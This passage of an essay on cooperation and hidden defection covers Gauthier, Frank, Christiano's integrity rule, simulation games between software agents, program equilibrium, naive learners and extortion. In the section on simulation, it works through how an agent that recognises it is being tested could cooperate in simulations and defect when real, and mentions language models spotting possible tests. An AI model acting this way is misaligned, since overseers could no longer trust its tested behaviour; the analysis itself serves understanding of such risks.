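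If other players can see a player's intentions, a private round may not hide a plan to defect. The philosopher David Gauthier built a defence of morality on this possibility in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His constrained maximiser cooperates with people it expects to cooperate, even in a single meeting where defecting would bring a higher payoff. A straightforward maximiser defects in that situation because it always chooses the higher payoff. Gauthier argued that people can judge one another's dispositions, though imperfectly, and that constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones if they recognise each other often enough.

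To apply his condition to the donation game, let constrained maximisers make up a share x of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability s. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it mistakes the other for its own kind and cooperates with probability m. A constrained maximiser then averages xs(b − c) − (1 − x)mc per meeting, while a straightforward maximiser averages xmb. With b = 3 and c = 1, constrained maximisers do better if s is more than twice m when they are half of the population, and more than six times m when they are a tenth. Even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, s must be more than 1.5 times m.

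In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions could make trustworthy people recognisable. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason not to cheat even when nobody will find out. If guilt and sympathy also show in the face and voice, and are hard to fake, other people can pick out partners who have them. People with these emotions give up money in some private rounds but gain partners who would otherwise stay away.

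Capraro and Halpern (2018), in *Translucent Players*, worked out how visible an intention must be for cooperation to pay in one prisoner's dilemma. The player plans to cooperate and thinks its partner will do so with probability h. If it changes its mind, it thinks the partner will notice with probability t and defect in response. Cooperating is worth hb − c on average, and defecting is worth (1 − t)hb. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

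thb ≥ c.

At b = 3 and c = 1, a player who is sure the partner would otherwise cooperate should cooperate if the chance of detection is at least one in three. If the player thinks the partner is only 50 per cent likely to cooperate, the chance of detection must be at least two in three. If that likelihood is below 33 per cent, the player should defect even if detection is certain, because there is too little cooperation to lose.

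This argument depends only on the player's beliefs. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people learn in everyday life that others can see their intentions, and carry that belief into anonymous experiments, where it is false. The belief could explain why they cooperate there, but it would not protect anyone against a player that knows how well it can hide its intentions.

In a lasting relationship, much less visibility is enough to make cooperation pay. One example is a partner that plays grim, cannot discover the act itself, and leaves for good if it senses that the player is about to defect. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 points. A secret defection is worth 21 if the partner doesn't sense it coming and 0 if it does, so it pays only if the player can hide its intention more than 20 times in 21, or about 95 per cent of the time.

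### Can people tell who will defect?

Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, tested this on 105 students in groups of three strangers. Each group talked for ten minutes. The students then learned that they would play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, in which they could keep $3 or give it, doubled, to the other person. They gave it in 66 per cent of cases. Afterwards they earned $1 for every correct guess about what the other two had done, both to them and to each other. Other students later watched videos of the conversations and guessed too.

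| Who guessed | Guesses | Correct | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person on the receiving end | 206 | 109 | 108.1 |
| The third person in the conversation | 206 | 112 | 116.5 |
| Viewers who learned of the game after the video | 409 | 228 | 210.4 |
| Viewers who knew of it beforehand | 411 | 213 | 206.6 |

Only the viewers who did not know about the game came close to beating chance (p = 0.06). Their small advantage came entirely from viewers judging the opposite sex, a difference that Manson and colleagues had not predicted. Four gestures that an earlier study had linked to selfishness (crossing the arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face) predicted nothing.

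The stakes were equivalent to b = 6 and c = 3. With 66 per cent of people cooperating, Capraro and Halpern's condition requires a 76 per cent chance that the partner detects a change of mind. Gauthier's condition requires s to be at least twice m, and the two are equal when people guess at chance. People who talk for ten minutes seem to fall far short of both conditions.

Even so, the study is a better test of Frank's and Gauthier's ideas than of Capraro and Halpern's. Nobody knew about the game during the conversation, so nobody could have been planning to defect, and the guessers could judge only character. They also guessed after making their own choices, and 87 per cent of the guesses about a partner matched what the guesser had just done to that partner. The guessers may have been justifying their own choices, or assuming that others were like them.

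Earlier experiments had more encouraging results. In one by Frank and colleagues, as Manson and colleagues describe it, people could talk for 30 minutes and make promises about the game, though nothing enforced them. Participants then predicted one another's choices better than chance, and at least two later studies replicated this. When people talk about the game, anyone planning to defect has an intention to hide, and others have a chance to catch the lie. On *Golden Balls*, where contestants also have to talk before they choose, liars received less cooperation only if they had told a particular kind of lie.

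Anyone who can fake a reliable sign of honesty also benefits from it. Making the sign difficult for defectors to produce does not solve this, because a mutant defector that could produce it as easily as a cooperator would spread. Manson and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and cite work suggesting that an arms race between fakers and sceptics could result in frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation. McNally and Jackson's mixture of cooperators and tactical deceivers is similar to that outcome.

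Frank did not expect defectors to disappear either, because inspecting partners takes effort and people stop doing it when defectors are rare. Suppose a cooperator can give up 0.3 points to inspect partners until it finds another cooperator. With b = 3 and c = 1, it then earns 1.7. If it accepts anyone, it earns 3x − 1 on average, where x is the share of cooperators. Inspection is therefore worthwhile only while x is below 90 per cent. Above that level nobody inspects and defectors do better than cooperators, so the population should settle near 90 per cent cooperators, even though inspection never fails.

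### Acting as if everyone knew

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, turned these arguments into a rule for people who judge actions by their consequences. In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), he weighs the consequences of each option as usual, except that he pretends choosing it "causes everyone to know" that he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is tempted to break a promise, he counts the harm of the other person having known all along that he would break it, in which case they would usually never have relied on him.

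This pretence treats every private round as public, and even lets a choice affect what people expected before it was made. Christiano defends it by arguing that other people base their expectations on past dealings with him and with people like him, on his reputation, on reasoning about what he would do, and on reading his character. Each of these gives his choice, or his disposition to make it, some influence on what they expect. He thinks their combined influence is close to what the pretence assumes.

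He also argues that a small chance of detection deters more than it seems to. If Alice's chance of catching Bob is 5 per cent instead of 50, she has reason to react about ten times as strongly when she catches him. She needs a larger penalty to deter him, and she has fewer observations, so she learns more from each.

The reputation models only partly support this. In Kim and Murase's model, the compensation is exact. But in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, players know which rounds are private and can repair their reputations in public ones. When b = 3 and half of all rounds are public, lowering the chance of detection from 50 to 5 per cent reduces the expected loss from a private defection from 2 points to 0.29.

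Christiano's rule is good advice for a self-interested player whose partners are likely enough to discover either a defection or the intention to defect. In a partnership worth 18 points, where defecting gains 1, a chance of about 5 per cent that they discover either one is enough. The rule also suits a player who often misjudges whether anyone is watching, or whose partners can see the player calculating. Christiano adds that following the rule is much simpler than working out when to make an exception.

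Beyond those cases, self-interest favours the private defector's policy, so the case for the rule needs a further premise, such as concern for other people or a view about rational choice. Christiano says that if complete integrity were best for society and something slightly less were best for him, he would happily give up the difference. He also uses updateless decision theory, in which a player chooses the policy that would have seemed best before learning what situation it was in. Someone who chooses this way keeps a promise even after receiving what they wanted in return, if people who keep such promises get better offers. In a note written six years later, Christiano still endorsed the rule but was less confident about the subject as a whole and more hesitant to retaliate.

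Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, defends the view about rational choice in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem* (2017). In his version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers you two glass boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing otherwise. People who would take both boxes seldom see the million, even though taking both seems harmless once it is in view. Even if the predictor reads you perfectly only 10 per cent of the time and guesses at random otherwise, as Critch supposes, being someone who leaves the $1,000 raises your expected winnings from the other box by about $100,000, far more than the $1,000 you give up.

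Critch compares the predictor to a person who assesses you and then trusts you with a valuable opportunity. Betraying that person is like taking the second box. Many decision theorists would reply that being trustworthy helps you get the opportunity, but that once you have it, nothing you do can take it away. Critch answers that you cannot be sure you already have it. If the other person predicts you by imagining your decision, your current reasoning may be the reasoning they are imagining.

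I think the argument is strongest between people who know each other well, because it requires the other person's trust to depend on what you are really like. In the small-talk study, people tended to guess that their partner would make the same choice they did, and their guesses had no detectable relation to what the partner chose. A stranger who trusts you only because they would cooperate themselves would have trusted a private defector too.

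Benjamin Ross Hoffman objects to Christiano's rule for a different reason. In *Taking integrity literally* (2017), he asks what the rule recommends to someone hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. If the neighbours would punish anyone they knew to be capable of this, imagining that they know counts against hiding the family. Christiano replied that the neighbours need only learn that he would act subversively if he disagreed with them that deeply. Hoffman answered that even this was dangerous to reveal under the Nazis. He argues that people who follow a rule based on what others would think will submit to any group violent enough to demand it.

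The models of reputation have the same limitation. They show how observers can enforce a norm, but the norm may be bad. Hoffman suggests separating the parts of a relationship in which people try to inform each other from those in which they try to conceal things, but he admits he has not worked out exactly where to divide them.

He also thinks the rule leaves out integrity of character, by which he means keeping one's beliefs separate from one's wishes. When he was running late, he used to tell friends he would arrive sooner than he did. He had an incentive to believe these estimates, since a shorter delay looks more like bad luck than bad planning. He then taught himself to predict his arrival as if he didn't care about the answer, and now often arrives before the time he gave.

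## What changes when one player can simulate the other?

Critch suggested that your reasoning might be taking place in someone else's imagination. This can be literally true for software, because anyone who has an agent's code can run a copy of it in an invented situation, watch what it does, erase the copy's memory and run it again. Other people can guess what you would do, but they can't copy you, and you would remember any test.

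Simulation also lets a partner deter defection in rounds it cannot watch. Suppose the partner simulates one private round for every ten real ones and stops cooperating for good if the simulated agent defects. If the agent cannot tell simulated rounds from real ones, a private round has a 10 in 11 chance of being real, in which case defecting saves 1 point. It has a 1 in 11 chance of being simulated, in which case defecting ends a relationship worth 18 points (at b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9). Defecting therefore gains 0.9 points on average and loses 1.6, so the agent should cooperate in private. With these values, the partner needs to run more than one simulation for every 18 real private rounds to deter defection.

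This assumes that a simulated agent cares about what happens to the real one. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) make the same assumption in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*. They argue that an AI agent could be unable to tell whether it is in a simulation, because it perceives everything through a stream of bits that a simulator could in principle supply. Such an agent could know exactly how the world works, and that others are running copies of it, without knowing whether it is one of the copies.

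### Paying to look

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other before deciding whether to trust them. In an example with payoffs from a follow-up paper, Bob sends a software agent to ask Alice for a loan of $100,000. If she walks away, both get nothing. If she trusts the agent and it cooperates, each makes $20,000. If it defects, it steals her money, so she loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. Without simulation, Bob does better by defecting whenever Alice trusts him, so she walks away.

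Suppose Alice can pay k to run the agent's code and learn exactly what it will do. The agent cannot tell that she has done so, or at least cannot react to it. She then trusts the agent if it will cooperate and otherwise walks away.

Let z be the probability that Bob's agent defects. Trusting it blindly gives Alice 20(1 − z) − 100z on average, and simulating gives her 20(1 − z) − k. The two are equal when 100z = k, so Bob must defect with probability k/100 to keep her indifferent. She would always trust blindly if he defected less often, and never if he defected more often.

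Bob gets 20 if he cooperates, whether Alice simulates him or not. If he defects, he gets 100 when she trusts him blindly and nothing when she simulates him. He is therefore indifferent between the two when she trusts him blindly 20 per cent of the time and simulates him the other 80 per cent. With both players indifferent, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

| Cost of simulation (k) | Bob defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average payoff | Bob's average payoff |
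|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80% | 18.8 | 20 |
| 5 | 5% | 80% | 14 | 20 |
| 10 | 10% | 80% | 8 | 20 |
| 15 | 15% | 80% | 2 | 20 |

At k = 5, Alice gets 6 less on average than she would from an agent that always cooperated. She spends 4 on simulation, loses 1 to theft, and misses out on 1 because the agent makes no profit for her when it defects. Theft succeeds in only 1 per cent of encounters. Once k exceeds 16.7, Alice's average payoff would be negative, so she walks away as before.

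Cheaper simulation reduces defection but cannot end it. If Bob always cooperated, Alice would have no reason to pay to simulate him, so she would trust him without checking, and he could then gain 80 by defecting. Defectors survive for the same reason in Frank's population, where people stop inspecting their partners once most people are honest.

Alice doesn't simulate more often as the cost falls, either. How often she simulates depends on what Bob stands to gain by defecting, while how often he defects depends on the simulation cost k and what she stands to lose. In the 2023 paper's example, cooperation earns each player 25, a theft earns Bob 150 and loses Alice 100, and simulation costs 7. Bob defects 7 per cent of the time, which is k/100. His larger gain from theft doesn't change that rate, but it makes Alice simulate more often, five times in six.

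Kovařík and colleagues prove that a low enough simulation cost makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players. Apart from some games with tied payoffs, this holds in any game where the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the player being simulated. But the players may not reach that equilibrium, because at any positive cost there is still another in which Bob defects and Alice walks away. She would only lose money by simulating an agent that is sure to defect.

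### When simulation does harm

In other games, simulation can hurt the player who uses it, even when it is free. Here is an example from the 2023 paper, with Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob plays Left because it gives him a higher payoff whatever Alice does. Alice therefore plays Down and gets 2, while he gets 1. If Bob expects her to simulate him, he can play Right, and her best reply is then Up, which gives her 1 and him 2. Alice's simulation thus gives Bob a way to commit to Right. When simulation is free, the original equilibrium also survives, but it would disappear if somebody paid Alice to simulate.

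Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose Alice and Bob could start a business that earns them 100 each, after which Bob would put his profits in an account with a four-letter password. Alice would not normally try to guess it, because a wrong guess would send her to jail. But if she can simulate Bob's choice of password, she can steal the money, so he refuses to work with her. In a zero-sum game, however, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation never hurts the player who uses it or helps the other.

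### When a simulation reveals only the odds

If Bob's agent makes its decision using a random number that Alice cannot predict, she can learn from simulation how likely it is to defect, but not whether it will. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that such randomness removes the whole benefit of simulation in the trust game.

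Suppose Bob starts with an agent that always cooperates, then replaces it with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. If Alice simulates the new agent, she will still trust it, because she expects 18.8 from trusting and 0 from walking away. Bob can keep lowering the cooperation rate until it reaches 83.3 per cent, where she expects 0 either way. If she still trusts the agent at that rate, he averages 33.3 instead of the 20 he got from always cooperating.

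Alice has already paid for the simulation when she decides whether to trust the agent, so she cannot insist on an agent good enough to repay her. Since she can expect to gain nothing from trusting and to lose k by simulating, she never simulates, and she walks away as in the original game. When a simulation reveals the agent's actual move, Bob cannot profit from randomising in this way, because Alice walks away exactly when the agent would have robbed her.

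The benefit returns if Alice can also partially trust Bob. For example, she might secretly register the business in a country with higher taxes and safer banks. This lowers profits but limits what the agent can steal.

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Full trust is now better for Alice than partial trust only if the agent defects less than 11.8 per cent of the time. Bob has a reason to stop at that rate, because he averages 29.4 from full trust there, but only about 11.8 if he goes higher and Alice switches to partial trust. The same rate leaves Alice with 5.9 on average, which can cover a simulation.

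In equilibrium, Bob usually sends this agent but occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates, then gives full trust or walks away depending on what she finds. Otherwise, she gives partial trust. At k = 2, Bob sends the defecting agent 8 per cent of the time and Alice simulates 31 per cent of the time. She averages 3.4 and he averages 17.2. The cost of simulation has to be below about 4.8, compared with 16.7 when a simulation reveals the actual move.

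Partial trust works only because the agent cannot tell how much Alice trusts it. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that in any game where the agent sees Alice's choice before it acts, letting her learn the odds of the agent's choices cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both players. Yet her inability to predict random choices sometimes helps. For example, Bob can protect his profits with a randomly generated password, so he no longer has to refuse to work with her.

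### Simulations within simulations

In the trust game, only Alice simulates. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (revised 2026) considers two agents who watch a simulation of themselves playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma before playing it.

One simulation is not enough to sustain cooperation. If simulated agents have no simulation to watch, agents who have just watched one know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do next, so they defect.

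To remove this clue, the device also shows the simulated agents a simulation, and the agents in that simulation another, and so on. At each level, the device has a small chance of stopping, so the chain eventually ends. The agents at the bottom choose without seeing a simulation. Those above them see what happened at every lower level before they choose. Only the choices at the top level, in the real world, affect payoffs.

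Let δ be the chance that the device runs another simulation. An agent that has just watched four nested simulations does not know whether it is itself being simulated. The chance that it is real is 1 − δ, or 10 per cent at δ = 0.9. Philosophers disagree about how to form such beliefs, but most of their methods give the same answer here because an agent never faces the same decision twice in one chain.

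Suppose both agents play grim, meaning they cooperate unless they have seen a defection at a lower level. With b = 3 and c = 1, defecting saves an agent 1 point if the agent is real. If it is in a simulation, the real agents will see the defection and defect too, so it loses the 2 points that mutual cooperation would have earned. At δ = 0.9, defecting gains 0.1 points on average and loses 1.8. Cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least c/b, which is one-third here.

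That is also the condition for grim to sustain cooperation in an ordinary repeated game, and Kovařík and colleagues prove that the two settings are equivalent. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real encounter to the last. The chance that exactly n simulations come before the real encounter is δⁿ(1 − δ), which is also round n + 1's share of the total weight in a repeated game. Any pair of strategies therefore earns the same average payoffs in both settings.

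Because of this equivalence, simulation has the same drawbacks as repeated games. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and one agent can use grim to force unfair terms on the other, such as being allowed to defect unpunished whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. A known limit on the number of simulations also prevents cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that has watched the maximum number of simulations knows that it is not being simulated itself, so it defects. The same reasoning then extends backward to agents that have watched fewer simulations, as it does to earlier rounds when players know which round is the last.

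### Programs that read each other

Agents that can read each other's code may not need a device to run the simulations. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined a single game in which each player submits a computer program to play for them, and every program can read the others. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing their own program while the others keep theirs.

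One of Tennenholtz's programs cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it in a prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and can get at most the payoff of mutual defection. Tennenholtz proved that similar programs can support a wide range of outcomes in any game, provided the players can reach the outcome by choosing independently and each gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold them to.

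But the two programs have to match exactly. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, the program would defect against a copy of itself that differed only in a comment. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoid this by looking for a proof that the other program will cooperate. Such a proof may be impossible to find, though, when the other program is, say, a large neural network.

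A program can instead simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's move. Two programs that both did this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoided this with a program that cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further and each level above copies it, so both programs always cooperate. If ε is 0.05, each program starts a chain of 19 simulations on average.

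Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat. Cooperating with it is the better choice if (1 − ε)b is greater than c, which is the condition for tit for tat with 1 − ε in place of δ. Both strategies depend on detecting the opponent's defection. Oesterheld's program can detect it because the opponent receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, and so cannot cooperate in one and defect in the other.

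Like tit for tat, the program also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which can let defectors invade. Oesterheld discussed how to avoid this in a February 2026 interview, AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One program in his earlier *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would very probably defect against an unconditional defector, so it doesn't cooperate with unconditional cooperators.

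With three players, each program has two others to simulate, and each of those simulations may start two more. If ε is small, simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, also show why a program cannot always rely on simulating one opponent at random. In one of their games, two players can each give everybody 3 points or take 8 for themselves, and a third player can punish either of them. If the third player sees only that one of them defected, it cannot tell whether that player defected unprovoked or in retaliation. Observers who lack context have the same problem when they judge a refusal to help.

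Their solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Each program can then simulate every player at every earlier step and see who defected first. In the example, a player who defects gains 5 points but loses 6, 3 from the punishment and 3 because the other player stops giving. The number of simulations still grows very quickly unless the programs store results and reuse them.

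If the programs have only private random numbers, they cannot achieve some cooperative outcomes. A program can defect at random, and the other programs' simulations may show it cooperating when it is about to defect.

### Bad copies and agents that notice

Everything so far assumes that the copy behaves exactly like the agent it represents. Suppose instead that Alice's simulation of Bob's agent is wrong one time in ten. At k = 5, Bob then defects 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5, and Alice's average payoff falls from 14 to 10.9. Even if simulation were free, he would defect 2.2 per cent of the time. If the simulation is wrong more than one time in six, Bob does better by defecting even when Alice always simulates, and she goes back to walking away. Translucency is similar, since it amounts to free but unreliable simulation.

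Bob might also show Alice one program and use another, or change the program after she has checked it. An honest Bob may be reluctant to show her the code because it could reveal trade secrets. Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* accounts for computing time by reducing players' payoffs according to how long their programs run, and still finds a wide range of equilibria.

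The greatest threat to simulation is an agent that can detect when it is being simulated. Some tasks are simple enough to rule this out. Kovařík and colleagues describe two donors, each willing to give generously to a charity if the other does. Each could send a program to a trusted third party, who would run the chain of simulations and donate what the top-level programs choose. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so they cannot detect which level they are on as long as the third party's computer is secure. If the programs had to make the payments through their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Agents that actively look for clues, as some language models do when they identify a possible test, are even harder to fool.

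An agent that recognises simulations can be a private defector, cooperating when it recognises one and defecting otherwise. Suppose Alice always simulates Bob's agent once, and the agent never mistakes the real encounter for a simulation. An honest agent earns Bob 20. A private defector earns him 100 if it recognises the simulation and nothing if it does not, so it is the better choice if it recognises more than one simulation in five. If it recognises half of them, Alice can deter Bob by running three, because the agent must recognise all three to fool her, which happens only one time in eight. This works only if the agent's chance of recognising each simulation is independent of whether it recognises the others. If the same flaw reveals them all, running more will not help her.

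## Do naive players learn to stop being exploited?

A player that cannot run a copy of its partner can still judge the partner by results. It tries different actions and does more of whatever earns the most. Such a player is a naive learner if it treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. A naive learner soon stops cooperating with an open defector, but it may keep cooperating with a private defector forever, and that may be the right choice.

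### Learning from payoffs alone

In Q-learning, the learner keeps an estimate Q of what each action is worth. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the latest result:

new Q = old Q + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate for the next round − old Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and α = 0.1, and a learner has learned to expect 2 points a round from cooperating with a certain partner. The partner secretly defects, so the learner loses 1 point and receives nothing. If we leave out the term for the next round, the learner's estimate falls from 2 to 2 + 0.1 × (−1 − 2) = 1.7.

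Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, describe a naive learner that uses gradient ascent instead. Its behaviour depends on one or more numbers, such as its probability θ of cooperating. It works out how its expected payoff V would change if it raised θ slightly, then takes a step in the direction that pays:

new θ = old θ + step size × slope of V

If the partner cooperates half the time when the learner cooperates and never when it defects, a learner that cooperates with probability θ earns an average of 3 × 0.5θ − θ = 0.5θ. The slope is 0.5, so a learner with a step size of 0.1 raises θ from 0.60 to 0.65, even though the partner cheats it half the times it cooperates.

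Neither rule represents cheating. A learner can adapt to a private defector only if its own payoff drops, it can connect the drop with the right partner, and it has an alternative with a higher payoff, which it often lacks.

### How much exploitation a learner will tolerate

Suppose a partner secretly defects in a fraction f of rounds and, in the rest, cooperates only if the learner does. A learner who always cooperates gives up 1 point every round and receives 3 points in a fraction 1 − f of rounds, so it averages 3(1 − f) − 1 points per round. The partner receives 3 points every round and gives up 1 in a fraction 1 − f of rounds, so it averages 2 + f. The learner can also leave, in which case both get 0.

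| Share of rounds defected in secret (f) | Learner's average | Exploiter's average | Learner's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | stay |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | stay |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | stay |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.6 | stay |
| 0.66 | 0.02 | 2.66 | stay |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | 2.7 | leave |

The learner stays until f passes two-thirds. Just below that point, the exploiter earns about 2.67 and the learner earns only slightly more than the 0 it would get by leaving. A cleverer learner with the same alternatives would stay too, if it took the partner's behaviour as given. More experience doesn't help, because the learner's estimates are already correct.

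If the learner could earn 1.5 points a round with another partner, it would leave once f passed one-sixth, which would limit the exploiter to about 2.17 points a round. In a group of many learners, this choice between partners can provide much of the deterrence against exploitation.

If no better partners are available, the learner has to be willing to lose points to limit exploitation. Suppose it leaves for good whenever the partner's defection rate f is above 0.1. If it leaves a partner who defects in a fifth of rounds, it loses 1.4 points a round and the partner loses 2.2. A partner who knows about this rule will keep f at 0.1. But if the partner doesn't know or can't change, the learner loses 1.4 points a round without improving the partner's behavior. A naive learner never adopts such a rule, because leaving lowers its payoff now and it ignores the effect on the partner's later behavior.

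### What the learner has to notice

A defector can exploit a slow learner for longer. Suppose a partner cooperates honestly until the learner's estimate is 2, then defects in every round. The estimate falls below 0 after two rounds if α is 0.5, after 11 if it is 0.1 and after 110 if it is 0.01. The defector collects 3 points in each of those rounds.

A fast learner can make the opposite mistake of leaving an honest partner. At α = 0.5, two bad rounds in a row are enough to make it leave. If 5 per cent of an honest partner's rounds turn out badly by chance, this happens after about 420 rounds on average. At α = 0.1 the learner would need about ten bad rounds in a row, so it almost never leaves by accident. Fast learners do make random defection riskier for an exploiter, since a short run of defections can end a relationship that was still worth keeping on average. An exploiter can mostly avoid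 this by spacing out its defections.

Noisy payoffs make it harder to choose a learning rate. Suppose an honest partner is worth an average of 2 points a round, another partner would give 1 point, and luck adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. At a learning rate of α = 0.1, the honest partner looks worse than the alternative about 19 per cent of the time. At α = 0.01, this falls to about 0.2 per cent, but the learner then needs hundreds of rounds to notice a real change. A private defector whose defections look like bad luck can exploit the learner during that delay.

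The learner also has to explore. If it never tries another partner, it never finds out that someone else would give it 1.5, and it keeps accepting any f up to two-thirds. If it leaves a good partner after some bad luck and never goes back, it never discovers its mistake. But exploring can mislead it. A learner that tries defecting against a tit-for-tat player gets 3 points at once, and the retaliation comes a round later. Unless its estimates account for the next round and what happened in the last one, it will attribute the 3 points to defecting and the retaliation to whatever it did next.

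Finally, the learner has to remember which partner did what. Suppose it meets ten partners equally often, nine honest and one who always defects. If it keeps a single estimate for all of them, that estimate settles at about 1.7, and the learner cooperates with everyone, including the defector. With a separate estimate for each partner, it stops cooperating with the defector after 11 meetings, or about 110 rounds.

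In *The Art of War*, Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015) built a player that makes full use of such a memory. It spends its first ten rounds with each partner choosing moves that reveal as much as possible about that partner's rule. Even when 5 per cent of moves were flipped at random, one such player could confidently identify 97 of 99 partners of the type hardest to recognise. None of the six standard strategies the researchers tried could invade a simulated population of these players, with 100 players in total.

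This player is not a naive learner, and it uses its memory for more than defence: once its own type is common, it defects against players of other types. Its rivals were also easy to study, because each based its move only on the last round with the same partner. A private defector's move depends on who is watching, so it would look like an honest cooperator over ten public rounds.

### Extortion

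At f = 0.4 in the table, the exploiter earns 2.4 points and the learner 0.8, a three-to-one ratio that stays the same if the learner cooperates less. If the learner cooperated in only half of the rounds, for example, the exploiter would average 1.2 and the learner 0.4. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, show that in the donation game such rules, which cooperate only after the other player has cooperated, and then only sometimes, belong to a larger family of extortionate strategies.

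Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, gave the general rule for the family. An extorter picks a factor χ (the Greek letter chi) above 1 and plays so that, in the long run,

extorter's score − P = χ × (victim's score − P),

whatever the victim does. P is the payoff for mutual defection. The extorter needs to remember only the last round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one strategy with a factor of 3 cooperates with these probabilities:

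| Last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the victim always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds. The victim then averages 21/11, or 1.91, and the extorter 41/11, or 3.73. Their gains over mutual defection are 0.91 and 2.73. No other way of playing would earn the victim more than 1.91.

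A learner comes to cooperate through small improvements in its own score. Suppose both players have been defecting and the victim cooperates once, then goes back to defecting. When it cooperates, the victim gets 0 instead of 1 and the extorter gets 5 instead of 1. The extorter then cooperates with probability 7/26, and each time it does so it has an even chance of cooperating again, so it makes about 0.54 cooperative moves on average. Each of those moves gives the victim 5 instead of 1. Overall, the victim gains about 1.15 points and the extorter about 3.46. The two scores are tied together, so every change that helps the victim helps the extorter three times as much. A learner that notices its own gain will cooperate more often.

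Press and Dyson simulated a victim that changes its strategy in small steps to raise its own score against an extorter with an extortion factor of 5. They varied how easily the victim could change each part of its strategy, and in every case the extorter ended up with its maximum score of 3.94 while the victim got 1.59. They did not prove that every such series of steps reaches that maximum, but they did prove that the victim can't escape extortion by having a longer memory or by changing its strategy quickly.

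The victim here sees every defection but still cooperates, because it responds to its own payoffs and not to how the extorter treats it. Hiding defections matters more against partners who would object to being treated this way.

Press and Dyson use the term "theory of mind" only for a victim who realises that the extorter could change strategy too. For this victim, the game resembles the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. If the victim goes back to mutual defection, it loses 0.91 points a round and the extorter loses 2.73. That may persuade the extorter to ask for less, but if the extorter has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention, defecting only hurts them both.

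Extortion usually fails within a single evolving population, but *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that it has better prospects between players from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it, provided the extorting side adapts more slowly than its victims. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) found that generous relatives of extortionate strategies do best within a single population.

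### People against extorters

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people give in to extortion as a naive learner would. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program, for 50, 30, 10 or 0 cents a round. They did not know how long the game would last or what they were playing against.

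Two of the programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, which means that when the players earned less than the 30 cents of full cooperation, the program bore more of the loss than the student did. Students would have earned the most against each program by cooperating in every round.

Students facing extortionate programs cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds, against 67.7 per cent for students facing generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. With the extortionate programs it rose only from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent, which may be due to chance. A third of the students facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

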